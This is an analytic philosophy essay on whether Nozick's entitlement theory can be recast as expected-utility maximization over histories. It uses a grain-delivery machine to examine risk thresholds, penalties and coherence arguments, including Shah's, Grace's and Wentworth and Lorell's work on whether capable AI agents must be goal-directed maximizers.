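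Two acts that are each acceptable can reasonably be unacceptable together. Huemer imagines a bomb that someone can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but that explodes if they cut both. Cutting one wire changes what cutting the other does. His principle therefore covers only acts that are each appropriate *whether or not* one performs the other, and says that doing both must then be appropriate too. The threshold violates this principle, because sending one sack has no effect on who owns the other. A finite penalty satisfies it, because if each delivery is worth more than 0.03k, the two together are worth more than 0.06k.

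### Whose risk is it?

A defender of thresholds could deny that the deliveries are independent in the relevant sense, because sending one sack nearly uses up the machine's allowance of risk. Huemer replies that this makes any large-scale policy impossible. Suppose the machine only sends sacks with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being someone else's. If nobody settles the doubts, the 513th delivery would take the total risk above 5%, so the machine isn't allowed to make it. It is also unclear whose deliveries count. If other machines' deliveries count, one machine may have to stop because of what another did. If they don't, a builder can get a new allowance by buying a second machine.

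Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the threshold by appealing to what an individual is entitled to object to. If one sack may be Ana's and the other Cara's, each person faces a 3% risk, which is below the limit. Nobody faces the combined risk of 5.91%, so nobody can object to it, and the machine may send both sacks. This reply suits entitlement well, because on Nozick's theory particular people have titles, and a theft wrongs the person who had the title.

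The conflict returns if both sacks may be Ana's, since she then faces the full 5.91%. It also returns if Ana and Cara hold their grain through a cooperative that has rights of its own. Lee-Stronach objects that the reply works only if groups never have such rights, which an entitlement theory could hardly accept, because people can put their holdings into common ownership.

Huemer's most damaging objection involves a soldier with a 10% limit on the risk to any one person. He can end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in the cities faces a risk above 10%, so the rule forbids the shooting and allows the massacre. A machine with a 5% limit could similarly empty one store chosen at random from 25, since each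 owner faces only a 4% risk, even though this is certain to be a theft and no entitlement theory would allow it. A builder could add a separate ban on acts that are certain to violate somebody's right, but the ban wouldn't cover an act that was 99% certain to violate one.

Patrick Hawley replied to Jackson and Smith with a rule in two steps. The machine lists everything it could do, including combinations, and removes every option whose risk is above the threshold. It then picks the best of what remains, perhaps by expected utility. In the case of the two sacks, it removes "send both" and sends one. This gives consistent instructions, but Lee-Stronach shows that it can remove too much. Suppose a doctor has to treat thirty patients. Each is 90% likely to respond well to drug A and otherwise responds well to drug B, and the wrong drug harms them. The chance that A suits all thirty is 0.9³⁰,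 or about 4%, so giving everyone A is 96% likely to harm somebody. A threshold of 95% therefore excludes giving everyone A, and also giving everyone B. A further rule against giving any patient the riskier drug excludes every mixture, so no option remains, although giving everyone A is plainly best.

Lee-Stronach thinks the argument succeeds only against a theory that forbids an act whatever the alternatives are. A theory could instead forbid any act with more expected violations than some available alternative. He doubts that many absolutists need the first kind of theory, but strict entitlement seems to be of that kind, because under it Ben's taking Ana's grain is wrong whatever else he could have done. Switching to the comparative version would give the machine consistent instructions, but it would also bring back the lexical priority that kept the sack from the neighbour because of a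 one-in-a-billion difference in risk.

### What expected value could add

These difficulties help explain why some philosophers consequentialize for pragmatic reasons. Lazar, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his procedure, first finds a ranking that matches a theory's verdicts under perfect information, then uses decision theory to work out its verdicts under imperfect information. Lee-Stronach sees a similar advantage over informal standards such as "reasonable risk", which require a new intuition for every case. Psychologists have found that people's intuitions about probability are often unreliable, so it would be useful to need fewer of them.

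Cases where title is certain leave k open, so the procedure also needs a judgment about a risky case, and one is enough to fix k. If we think the torn sack is worth sending for any benefit above 3 but nothing less, k must be 100, so a 10% doubt requires a benefit above 10. The method can also expose a conflict between judgments. If someone makes that judgment and also thinks that a benefit of 1,000 could never justify an act that is certainly theft, no value of k fits both, and they must change one of the judgments or give up the formula.

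Graham Oddie and Peter Milne argued in 1991 that we should maximize expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. Their premise was that an extra 0.01 of probability should matter equally whether it raises the chance of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.11 or from 0.9 to 0.91. A 5% threshold violates this premise, because going from 4.5% to 5.5% can change the verdict completely, while going from 10% to 11% changes nothing. Lazar accepts multiplying by probabilities but calls their defence of the premise "table-thumping", since a believer in thresholds will reject it.

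Lazar argues that any verdict we can reach by adjusting the probabilities can also be reached by adjusting the utilities, so we should adjust whichever one the justification supports changing. For instance, he thinks killing an innocent person in war is worse the more likely it was that the victim was innocent, because taking the larger risk shows less respect. That is a moral reason, so the adjustment belongs in the utility. Taking Ana's sack might score −100 if the machine thought it 3% likely to be hers and −200 if it thought it 60% likely. The record of a history would then have to include what the machine believed when it acted.

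Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, were more guarded. They concluded that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, but that other versions fit less easily, so decision theory isn't necessarily neutral between them.

Expected utility represents permissions poorly. Under certainty, giving *Stay* and *Gift* the same utility captured Ana's freedom to keep her grain or give it away. Suppose that the machine, when it carries out her gift, has a 0.1% chance of taking a unit of Cara's by mistake. With k = 100, the expected utility of the gift falls from 1 to 0.9. Keeping the grain still scores 1, so Ana may no longer give it away. If the utility also counts the gift's benefit to Ben, and that benefit is worth more than 0.1, she may no longer keep it. She is free to do either only if the benefit is worth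 exactly 0.1.

No choice of penalty solves this, because maximizing itself causes the problem. Lazar's *Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options* (2017) argues that permissions to favour or sacrifice one's own interests require changing the decision rule as well as the values. In *Duty and Doubt* he still compares outcomes and multiplies by probabilities, but rejects the maximizing rule. His example, from Frances Kamm, shows why a single scale is not enough. You may play golf instead of taking a great personal risk to save a drowning child, and you may save the child instead of keeping an appointment, but you may not play golf instead of keeping the appointment. Lazar also argues that the project matters in practice because engineers build artificial agents on decision theory, and without a deontological version these agents will all be consequentialists.

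### Does the format distort the theory?

Schroeder doubts that the pragmatic benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Colyvan, Cox and Steele ask how a believer in duties would rank a "mixed act", such as one that is equally likely to fulfil an obligation or to be morally neutral. They value the way decision theory draws attention to such questions. Schroeder answers that the question may not make sense. A follower of Kant may judge an act by the principle on which the person acts, and an act done on a given principle either fulfils the obligation or doesn't. If so, philosophers who ignored mixed acts had a good reason to.

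This answer is less convincing for entitlement. Whether sending the sack takes something of Ana's depends on who owns it, not on the machine's principles. The machine faces a 3% chance of taking her grain, and any theory meant to guide it has to deal with that chance. One could hold that Ana has a right against the risk itself, so that the machine wrongs her even if the sack turns out to be Ben's. But then the theory must specify how large a risk she has a right against, which is the question about thresholds again.

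Schroeder also argues that a shared format skews discussion towards whatever it expresses easily. Adding and averaging values seems natural in decision theory, while moral dilemmas and defeasible obligations (duties that other considerations can override) may need complicated mathematics and so look suspect. The penalty k illustrates the problem here. Nothing in Nozick's theory corresponds to it, but the formula needs a value for it, and once a number is in place, people easily forget that nobody argued for it. A builder could avoid the number by keeping the ban outside the utility, as a limit on which acts the machine may consider, though that limit would need its own rule for doubtful cases. Schroeder finds Lazar's use of the method more promising than the others because it aims only to extend certain theories to uncertain cases.

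### The declining weights under risk

The shrinking weights (1, 0.2, 0.04 and so on, for a machine that can seize at most three units a day) were also chosen for their order. They rule out a violation that is certain to happen today as a way of preventing later ones, but they allow some risk of a violation today. Three certain seizures tomorrow have a total weight of 0.6, so the machine will accept any risk below 60% of seizing a unit today to prevent them. A rule that counts only today's expected violations would forbid even a 3% risk.

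Whether the machine takes a smaller risk depends on when the seizures it could prevent would happen. A 3% risk today carries a penalty of 0.03. The machine will take that risk to prevent one certain seizure tomorrow, which carries a penalty of 0.2, but not to prevent three certain seizures on day 3, whose penalties total only 0.024.

Steeper weights help only up to a point. If each day's weight is r times that of the day before, all later violations together can lower utility by at most 3r/(1 − r). To keep this below the expected loss from a 3% risk today, r must be less than 0.03/3.03, or about 0.0099. A violation tomorrow would then count for less than a hundredth of one today, but the machine would still run a 1% risk of theft today to avoid thefts that are certain to happen later. Since a risk can be arbitrarily small, no fixed positive r gives today's violations priority at every level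 of risk.

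## Whether a utility over histories says anything

Someone who is free to choose the record, the weights and the treatment of risk can fit a utility function to almost any set of verdicts, so the function may be uninformative. Nozick (1968) raised this suspicion about maximizing theories in general in *Moral Complications and Moral Structures*, six years before he published the entitlement theory.

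### A function that gives every permitted act a 1

Nozick was looking for a structure that would generate a person's judgments about which acts are impermissible. One candidate was the maximization of some quantity. He assumed that utilitarianism is inadequate, but he thought that some other maximizing view might still be right. The trouble is that a suitable quantity is too easy to find. Let T be any complicated theory that isn't about maximizing anything, and define

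f(A) = 0 if T forbids the act A, and f(A) = 1 if it doesn't.

Anyone who always picks an act with the highest available f obeys T, as long as T permits at least one of the options. Nozick called such a function "gimmicky" and said that an interesting maximizing structure needs a function that nobody made up for the purpose. The simplest utility for the grain case, with 1 for *Stay* and *Gift* and 0 for *Theft*, is gimmicky in this sense, because one has to know which acts the entitlement theory permits before assigning the numbers.

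He compared the trick with expected utility theory. If someone's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, the theory uses those preferences to construct a function that the person acts as if they were maximizing. Aristotle asked whether we do everything for the sake of one thing. "Yes, utility" would be a poor answer, because the word only summarizes the many things the person prefers.

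Excluding such answers would require a way to tell a single thing from many things described as one. Nozick thought this was about as hard as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's problem about contrived predicates, and he did not pursue it further. Goodman's "grue" applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Most people can see that "grue" is contrived, but it is difficult to state a general rule that excludes it.

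### A utility that every policy maximizes

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used a similar construction to answer an argument that highly capable AI systems will maximize expected utility and will therefore pursue goals in ways that endanger people. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs his reply, which begins with the observation that any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

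Let π be the agent's policy, which here picks an action for every possible history h. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose that the agent acts N times and adds up its scores.

1. No action scores more than 1, so no policy can score more than N.
2. π scores 1 every time, so it scores N.
3. A policy that ever acts differently from π scores 0 on that occasion, so it scores at most N − 1.

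Following π is therefore the only way to get the highest score, even under uncertainty. A machine that doesn't know who owns a sack of grain still scores N for certain by following π.

The proof assumes that every policy acts the same number of times. Suppose π has the machine switch itself off with its third action, for a score of 3. A policy that stays on instead loses one point, but it could then act seven more times and score as much as 9. To prevent this, one can award points only while the whole history so far is one that π would have produced, so that staying on scores 2.

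The construction works for any π. A machine that leaves gifts alone and reverses thefts maximizes its own U, and so does a machine that robs Ana every morning. Even a machine that twitches at random maximizes the U that rewards exactly the twitches that occur.

### Three complaints that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls utilities over histories trivial might mean any of the following:

- *Existence*: some utility function fits every policy, or every moral theory.
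- *No prediction*: calling an agent a utility maximizer therefore tells us nothing about what it will do.
- *No information*: each particular utility function is itself uninformative.

Shah's construction proves that every policy maximizes some utility function over histories. Nozick's proves that a suitable function f exists for every moral theory that always permits at least one act, if f may give the same act a different score in each choice. The existence of these functions also supports the complaint about prediction, at least if "tells us nothing" means "rules nothing out". Suppose the machine will face ten situations with two options in each. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies, and learning that it maximizes some function of histories rules out none of them.

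The complaint about information doesn't follow. If we learn that the machine maximizes the U built from one specified policy, only one of the 1,024 policies is left. Ana would want to know whether the machine has a guard's U or a thief's. Neither function contains anything that wasn't already in the policy it was built from, but someone who doesn't know the policy can learn it from the function.

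Nozick's f has the further advantage that an agent can fall short of it, which is impossible with Shah's U because U comes from what the agent does. Nozick's f comes from what a theory permits, so Ben gets a 0 when he takes the grain. Telling a thief to maximize f therefore gives him an instruction he isn't already following.

### Could "maximize the good" be false?

Brown worries that if every moral theory had a consequentialist counterpart, "an act is right if and only if it maximizes the good" would amount to "an act is right if and only if it is right". To make consequentializers' task as easy as possible, he even lets them define the good as what ought to be maximized, which turns consequentialism into the claim that what ought to be maximized ought to be maximized.

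Brown argues that this can be false, although it sounds like a tautology. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning releases a substance, which they called phlogiston. "The substance that burning releases is released by burning" also sounds like a tautology, but it is false because no such substance exists. Similarly, Brown's sentence is true only if exactly one thing ought to be maximized, meaning that maximizing it is both necessary and sufficient for acting rightly. (Every act maximizes the number of integers, so maximizing it is necessary for acting rightly but not sufficient.) Theories that violate his conditions of agent neutrality, no dilemmas and dominance imply that there is no such thing.

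So if the ranking has to stay the same across choices and agents, some moral theories have no such ranking. This gives consequentialism some content, but it does little to set entitlement apart, because a theory that required everyone to take as much of Ana's grain as possible would pass Brown's test too. How much the test excludes also depends on what counts as an outcome. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends a version of consequentialism that assesses states "in a first-personal guise", and argues against Brown and others that even agent-neutral consequentialism can then include agent-centred constraints.

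Dreier holds that every plausible theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same view in two notations. He concludes that the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is empty, and he treats this as a finding rather than a problem to avoid, as Brown does.

This is more believable because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general method for such translations. If a theory says that acts are right because they are F, and we add that an act is F if and only if it is G, the result gives the same verdicts as a theory on which acts are right because they are G. For example, one could turn entitlement into a theory about God's will by adding that an act accords with God's will if and only if it takes nothing without the owner's consent. Nobody would conclude from this that Nozick's own theory is about God's will.

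Even if Dreier is right, only the label is empty, because theories still differ in what he calls their "active ingredients", the features that determine whether an act ought to be done. A utilitarian and a follower of Nozick disagree about some of Ben's thefts, however their theories are written. Theories also still differ in whether they are agent-neutral or agent-centred, a contrast Dreier had emphasized in 1993, when they are written as utilities over histories.

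There is also some reason to doubt that "has a top-ranked outcome" and "ought to be done" are interchangeable. The encyclopedia gives an example from Frank Jackson. Wonderful things will happen if I raise both arms, dreadful things will happen if I raise only my left, and anything else has an acceptable result. I am free to raise both, but I know that if I raise my left arm, I won't raise my right. If an act's status depends on its own outcome, I ought not to raise my left arm, because dreadful things would follow, but if it depends on the best option that includes the act, I ought to, because raising both arms includes raising the left. Two people could agree about how every outcome ranks and still disagree about this act, so a rule that takes us from rankings to acts is more than a definition.

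The objection that a utility over histories is a gimmick is a problem only for earnest consequentializers, who need an independent reason for the ranking. A contrived consequentialist counterpart is enough for notational or pragmatic purposes.

### What coherence arguments establish

In the debate about AI, people who expect capable agents to maximize utility usually defend this view with a coherence argument. Suppose there are three ways to distribute the grain, X, Y and Z, and the machine will burn a litre of fuel to move from X to Y, another to move from Y to Z, and a third to move from Z back to X. After all three moves, it has burned three litres of fuel and the grain is distributed as it was at the start. According to the argument, a capable agent would get rid of preferences that lead it to waste resources like this, and an agent without such preferences must be maximizing expected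 utility.

But the machine has wasted fuel only if its preferences are about where the grain is. If they are about whole histories, it may rank the history with the round trip highest. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, who wanted to spend some time in Paris.

Restricting preferences to momentary states avoids this difficulty, but it excludes reasonable aims. If someone wants Ana never to be robbed, no snapshot of the grain store shows whether that aim has been achieved. The restriction also requires deciding which differences between states count. After the round trip, the clock is later and the tank is emptier, so strictly speaking the machine never returns to the same state, and its three choices don't contradict one another.

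Many coherence arguments rely on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent's preferences among gambles can be represented by expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The outcomes of the gambles may be states or histories, so the theorem doesn't determine what preferences should be about. Nothing in the theorem concerns waste or exploitation either, so the claim that capable agents will satisfy the axioms needs a separate argument.

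That argument is especially doubtful for completeness, which requires the agent either to prefer one of any two gambles or to be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose the machine has no preference between delivering a sack to Ana and delivering one to Ben, and still has none when a handful of grain is added to either sack. This is a gap in its preferences, because an indifferent agent would choose the heavier sack. Someone could try to exploit the gap by getting the machine to give up a full delivery to Ana for one to Ben, and then that for a slightly smaller delivery to Ana. The machine can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this rule never requires it to act against a preference, so it can avoid exploitation without having complete preferences.

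Shah's U would still fit the behaviour of such a machine, even though no utility function represents its preferences. Grace thinks Shah's argument overlooks this difference between behaviour and preferences. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. The other wants to go out but can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave the same way, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees.

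She makes the same point about an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by accepting access only in the evenings. A suitable utility function would make this sequence ideal. But if the program actually prefers that its user have more money and a better membership, and only weighs these preferences differently in each comparison, its own preferences give it a reason to change.

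Grace also objects that Shah's argument concerns only what is logically possible, whereas coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any impossible. If an agent values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, she expects it to settle on about twelve, and thinks it much less likely to come to value the exact sequence of trades it has been making. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

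This weakens the complaint about prediction, though it is hard to tell by how much. Grace concedes that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, that humans remain incoherent in well-known experiments, and that the pressure may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences. The pressure also doesn't protect Ana, because a machine that consistently prefers to rob her has no incoherence to correct.

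### Getting content back by restricting the utility

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell get a definite result by limiting what the utility may depend on. Their agent knows exactly which state each action leads to, and it values only the state at some fixed final time.

Suppose a machine always leaves the grain where it is, although it could move 2 units either way, and let v be the value of the final holdings. Leaving the grain at (6, 4) is optimal only if v(6, 4) is at least as high as v(4, 6), and leaving it at (4, 6) is optimal only if v(4, 6) is at least as high as v(6, 4), so the two values must be equal. If the machine does the same with every possible distribution, all final holdings must have the same value, and any other policy would then be optimal too. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy requires all final states to have the same value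 exactly when contradictory choices of this kind link them all.

They call the absence of earlier rewards "load-bearing", because if those rewards can be chosen freely, every policy is again optimal for some non-trivial values. They compare this to electric fields. A suitable arrangement of charges can produce any field, but only certain fields are possible in empty space away from the charges. Similarly, coherence restricts what an agent does now for the sake of something distant, while an agent that cares about its present action can do anything.

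If no one is entitled to have the grain moved, entitlement theory requires the machine to leave it alone, however much each person holds. That policy fits only uniform final values. A follower of Nozick can't accept the restriction to final values, because the theory was never about final holdings.

Other restrictions also give a utility over histories content. Suppose 2 units went from Ana to Ben yesterday, by gift or by theft. Today the machine can leave them with Ben or move them back to Ana without asking him. It has four possible policies: always leave them, always move them back, move them back only after a theft, or move them back only after a gift.

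| What the utility may depend on | Policies that it can make strictly best |
|---|---|
| final holdings | always leave them; always move them back |
| whether the final holder of the 2 units is entitled to them | move them back only after a theft; move them back only after a gift |
| the whole history | all four |

A utility that depends only on final title excludes as many policies as one that depends only on final holdings, and unlike the latter it can recommend what the entitlement theory requires. A utility that depends on the whole history excludes no policies, because the four possible outcomes are all different and can be ranked in any order. Similarly, if each state in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem contains a full record of the past, two different states can never lead to the same final state, so the machine can't make contradictory choices. A restriction on the utility excludes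 policies by ignoring some details of the history, but it can still take the past into account.

A utility that depends only on final title still misses some takings. If the machine takes Ana's grain on Tuesday and returns it on Wednesday, everyone is entitled to what they hold at the end of the week. To count the taking, the utility has to depend on events along the way, which the theorem doesn't allow. But we don't have to let it reward arbitrary events. If every taking lowers the utility by the same amount and nothing else matters, no choice of that amount makes it strictly best to rob Ana on Mondays and respect her title on Tuesdays.

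### A rule for tracing title and a table of verdicts

One builder could give the machine a table with a score for every history, and another could give it the register of titles and a rule that each taking lowers the score by 1. The scores agree on every history in the table. But if three things can happen each day, the table must triple in length to cover one more day, while the rule already applies to that day without getting longer.

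The rule also decides cases that nobody thought of when writing it. Suppose Ana steals 2 units of grain from Cara and gives them to Ben, who sells them to Eve, who doesn't know about the theft. Under the rule, Ana had no title to pass on, so neither Ben nor Eve acquires one, and the machine may not treat the grain as Eve's. Many people would say that an honest buyer should keep what she paid for. If they are right, the rule is wrong. A builder who instead waits for people's verdict on the case and enters it in the table avoids this risk but learns nothing from the table.

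This answers the charge that the utility has no content, but not Nozick's complaint, because compactness doesn't distinguish his gimmicky function from an interesting one. If T is a short rule for tracing title, then f is only one line longer and decides every case that T decides. Similarly, a short program for a policy needs only a small addition to calculate Shah's U for that policy, whereas the U for a long series of random twitches will usually need a description about as long as the series. In both cases, the function is compact because the theory or policy it is built from is compact.

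So when the machine can predict with certainty where each act leads, the instruction to maximize adds nothing to the entitlement theory. Under uncertainty, it adds a rule about risk. If the penalty for theft is fixed, the benefit needed to justify risking a theft is proportional to the probability of the theft. Someone could accept Nozick's definition of entitlement and reject this rule.

Compactness also depends on the language. Suppose someone coins the word "vested" for grain that Ana holds before Friday or Ben holds from Friday on. "Never remove vested grain" is a short rule, but it is as contrived as "grue". A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post similarly objected that, for any system, one can find a coding scheme in which the states it brings about have the shortest descriptions. Another replied that a translation manual of fixed length connects any two general-purpose schemes,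 so the lengths they assign can't differ by more than the length of the manual. The first commenter answered that the differences could still be enormous.

The objector is right about short rules, because the manual may be longer than the rules being compared. A better defence of the title register is that its vocabulary does not depend on the verdicts. People talked about gifts, sales, consent and fraud long before anyone wanted to score a grain machine, and they can often agree that Ana consented while disagreeing about whether the resulting distribution is just.

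That defence fails if the rule's inputs already contain the verdicts. Suppose Ana agrees to give up 2 units because her children are hungry and Ben is the only person selling medicine. Someone has to enter "consent" or "no consent" in the record. If they decide by judging whether the transfer was just, the record stores their verdict, and the compact rule relies on a table of verdicts entered case by case.

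In 1968 Nozick himself doubted that short rules could cover every case. He described people who start with exceptionless moral principles, complicate them to fit one hard case after another, and finally stop believing they can state any correct ones. He thought lawyers would recognize the experience, because legislatures never foresee every case. The title register could become complicated in the same way. A builder might add a clause for honest buyers, then one for mixed grain and another for desperate sellers. These clauses improve the rule if each follows from a reason that also decides other cases, but if each only records what people said about the latest case, the rule is turning back into a table.

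## Whether the ranking explains why taking is wrong

Suppose a builder has a short rule for scoring histories, and it never gives a wrong verdict about Ana's grain. If someone asks why Ben may not take 2 of her units, the builder can reply that the history in which he takes them scores lower. A follower of Nozick would reply that the units are Ana's and that she hasn't agreed. Both explanations apply to exactly the same takings, so no further case could show that either is mistaken about what Ben may do, but one could still be mistaken about why he may not take the grain.

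### Is theft wrong because it is bad?

E. F. Carritt in 1928 and W. D. Ross in 1939 thought that consequentialists had the order of explanation backwards. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes their objection, a broken promise may well be bad, but only because it is wrong to break promises. Theft seems to fit the same pattern. If the wind blows 2 units of Ana's grain into Ben's store, she loses as much as in *Theft*. *Theft* is the worse history because of what Ben does, and it is hard to say what is bad about that without mentioning that he had no right to do it. But if the theft is bad because it is wrong, its badness can't also explain why it is wrong.

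Portmore thinks it is his opponents who have the order of explanation backwards. On his view, whether an act is right depends on the agent's reasons for and against it, and those reasons depend on her reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. In support, he points out that anyone who acts intentionally is trying to make the world go a certain way. She need not be aiming at an effect beyond the act itself, since someone can run just to run. It would then be strange if she ought to do anything other than what best achieves the aims she ought to have.

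The example of running makes the premise easy to accept but weakens the argument. If the whole aim of an act can be to do it, Ben's reason to prefer the history in which he leaves the grain alone might just be his reason to leave it alone. Carritt and Ross could agree that every act has an aim and still hold that wrongness comes first in the explanation.

Portmore also argues from simplicity. He thinks even a believer in side constraints should accept that people ought to have certain aims, such as saving lives and keeping promises. Without these aims, the believer can't explain why someone who breaks a trivial promise to save a life should regret breaking it, or why people ought to save lives when no constraint is at stake. Once we accept the aims, we can give some of them extra weight and do without the constraints. For strict entitlement, though, the aim of not taking would need absolute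 priority over the others. Portmore grants that such a theory would give the same verdicts as a side constraint and would differ only about why they hold. His explanation uses one fewer kind of principle, which is some reason to prefer it, but hardly a decisive one.

We can see that the disagreement is real by imagining that somebody changes her mind. Suppose a believer shares the consequentialist's verdicts only because she thinks that God commands what they require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if she became convinced that God wills us to torture children for fun, she would have to say that torturing them was right, and the consequentialist wouldn't. Now suppose an argument convinces people that everyone, Ben included, ought to prefer the history in which he takes the 2 units. A consequentialist must then say that he may take them, but a follower of Nozick can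 accept the argument and still say that he may not, because Ana hasn't agreed.

### Better relative to Ben

Matching side constraints exactly seems to require a ranking that differs from one agent to another. Mark Schroeder (not the S. Andrew Schroeder who distinguished the three motives for consequentializing) doubts that we understand what such a ranking is about. Hurley quotes his complaint in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*. Mark Schroeder understands what it is for an outcome to be good, or good *for* someone, but when philosophers talk about what is good *relative to* someone, he writes, "This is where I get lost."

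Suppose Ben can prevent two thefts by stealing from Ana himself. If he refrains, there will be more thefts, so the outcome isn't better overall, and he will go hungry, so it isn't better for him. The agent-relative ranking still places this outcome higher relative to him. If we only know it ranks higher because we already know he ought to refrain, the ranking can't explain why he ought to.

Portmore reads the ranking as a claim about what Ben ought to prefer. This answers Mark Schroeder, because people do have views about what someone ought to prefer. It also accounts for something egoism and utilitarianism have in common. Both require an agent to bring about the outcome she ought to prefer, but they disagree about whether that is more pleasure for herself or more pleasure overall. We still need to know why Ben ought to prefer two thefts by other people to one of his own. If the answer is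 that stealing would be wrong, Carritt and Ross were right.

### Clean hands

Stephen Emet and Christopher Howard argue that any consequentialist explanation of why it is wrong to harm someone will be about the agent instead of the victim. In a case from Howard's *Consequentialists Must Kill* (2021), the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Howard thinks you must refuse because of the value of the sixth person, whom you may not use as a mere means. A consequentialist has to appeal to what you ought to prefer, and Howard thinks the only preference that gives the right verdict is a self-indulgent one for keeping your own hands clean. Emet similarly traces the reason to the respect that you owe the victim. The same objection seems to apply to a utility that subtracts 1 for each of the machine's own takings, because Ana's loss matters in it only as something the machine did.

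Portmore replies that this inference is fallacious. A reason can have its source in the victim and still reach the agent by way of a preference, just as water can come from a spring and still come out of a pipe. He calls his own theory Kantsequentialism, because it combines an agent-relative ranking with Immanuel Kant's idea that people are ends in themselves. It derives the prohibition in four steps:

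1. People have a value that calls for respect, and we owe them that respect.
2. Respecting them requires us to adopt the aim of not treating them as mere means.
3. This aim generally has priority over others, so an agent ought to prefer an outcome in which she doesn't use someone as a mere means, even if using him would prevent several other people from doing the same.
4. An act is permissible only if the agent has no alternative whose outcome she ought to prefer.

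To show that this doesn't amount to caring about clean hands, Portmore adapts a case from Emet. You have given Valentino 2 cubic centimetres of a slow poison, and Yasmin has given Vladimir and Vasily 1 each. One cubic centimetre is enough to kill. You then receive 2 cubic centimetres of antidote, which neutralizes an equal amount of poison. If you cared most about clean hands, you would save Valentino to avoid becoming a murderer. Kantsequentialism can tell you to save the other two. You have already used Valentino as a mere means and can't undo that, so all that remains is to save as many people as possible.

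This is a good answer to the charge that every agent-relative ranking is self-centred, but it is less clear that the ranking adds anything to the explanation. The first step already says that we owe people respect, and one could infer from this that we may not use them, without mentioning preferences. Portmore would still call his theory consequentialist, because he classifies theories by what directly makes an act right, whatever the deeper explanation. He accepts that others define the term differently and doesn't think much depends on which definition we use.

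Portmore does think that constraints have something to do with the agent. In a case from Lopez and colleagues, Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house, but he can help either Mark or the other two. It seems that he should break his promise to Mark. But if breaking it would only enable David to keep *his* promises to Bill and Frank, it seems that Joe should keep his promise to Mark. Mark has the same value in both versions, so Portmore concludes that the difference must come from Joe's special responsibility for his own promises.

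Another explanation, which doesn't require Joe to care about his record, is that a promise gives one person a claim against another. In the first version, Mark, Bill and Frank all have claims against Joe, and he can satisfy either one of them or two. In the second version, Bill and Frank have claims against David, so Joe has only Mark's to satisfy. Entitlement has the same structure, because Ana's right to her grain is a claim against Ben, the machine and everybody else who might take it. If we describe only Ana's value or only Ben's responsibility, we leave out one party to the claim.

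### Translating the other way

Sachs (2008), in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, argues that consequentializing can't give consequentialism an advantage, because its rivals can usually adopt the results. Earnest consequentializers are drawn to the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the outcome one ought to prefer. If they find a ranking on which this idea fits every verdict of the entitlement theory, a follower of Nozick can adopt the same ranking. She then agrees that bringing about a top-ranked outcome is always permissible, but she can still think that theft is wrong because of the victim's title.

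Sachs's derivation relies on "the transitivity of consistency", which isn't a valid principle. "It is Monday" is consistent with "it is raining" and with "it is dry", but those two are inconsistent with each other. The conclusion still holds, because a theory that contains no claims about how outcomes rank can't conflict with a ranking, and its verdicts together with a ranking that matches them imply the attractive idea. Sachs excludes theories that already rank outcomes, such as Ross's.

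The two sides can't share a claim about what *makes* acts right, which Sachs calls a determination claim. A consequentializer can therefore avoid Sachs's argument by adding that acts are permissible *because of* what the agent ought to prefer. But then the attraction of consequentialism depends on that claim, which Carritt and Ross denied.

Hurley shows that translation also works in the opposite direction. To "deontologize" a theory, one treats whatever it counts in favour of an outcome as a reason for the action that produces it. Egoism normally says that you ought to bring about the outcome that is best for you. The deontologized version says that you ought to do what you have the best reasons to do, and that you have the best reasons to do whatever turns out best for you. Nobody would think that this translation supports deontology, so being able to consequentialize Nozick's theory doesn't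 support consequentialism either.

Hurley also thinks that the charge about clean hands arises only if we start from outcomes. If theft is basically a bad thing to *happen*, it is puzzling that Ben should care more about his own thefts than about other people's. The puzzle disappears if theft is basically a bad thing to *do*, because each person then has a reason not to do it. This is the more natural way to think about entitlement, but Hurley concedes that the notion of value here is very thin, since the best action is just the one that good reasons decisively support. We would still have to explain why Ben has a good reason to leave Ana's grain alone.

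Hurley calls a ranking an "explanatory fifth wheel" if it merely copies a previous judgment about which actions are permissible. Nozick's gimmicky function, which gives every permitted act a 1, is an example.

In a later paper, *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, Hurley goes further and argues that some standard theories can't be consequentialized. Derek Parfit imagined a gangster who pays for his coffee for purely selfish reasons. For Aristotle and Kant, as Hurley reads them, the gangster does the right sort of thing but doesn't act rightly. A ranking that ignores his motives can't capture the second judgment. To capture it, the ranking must place paying for the right reasons at the top, which requires the whole of Aristotle's or Kant's account of which reasons are right. Hurley thinks the result is just the original theory, described in terms of what happens when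 people follow it.

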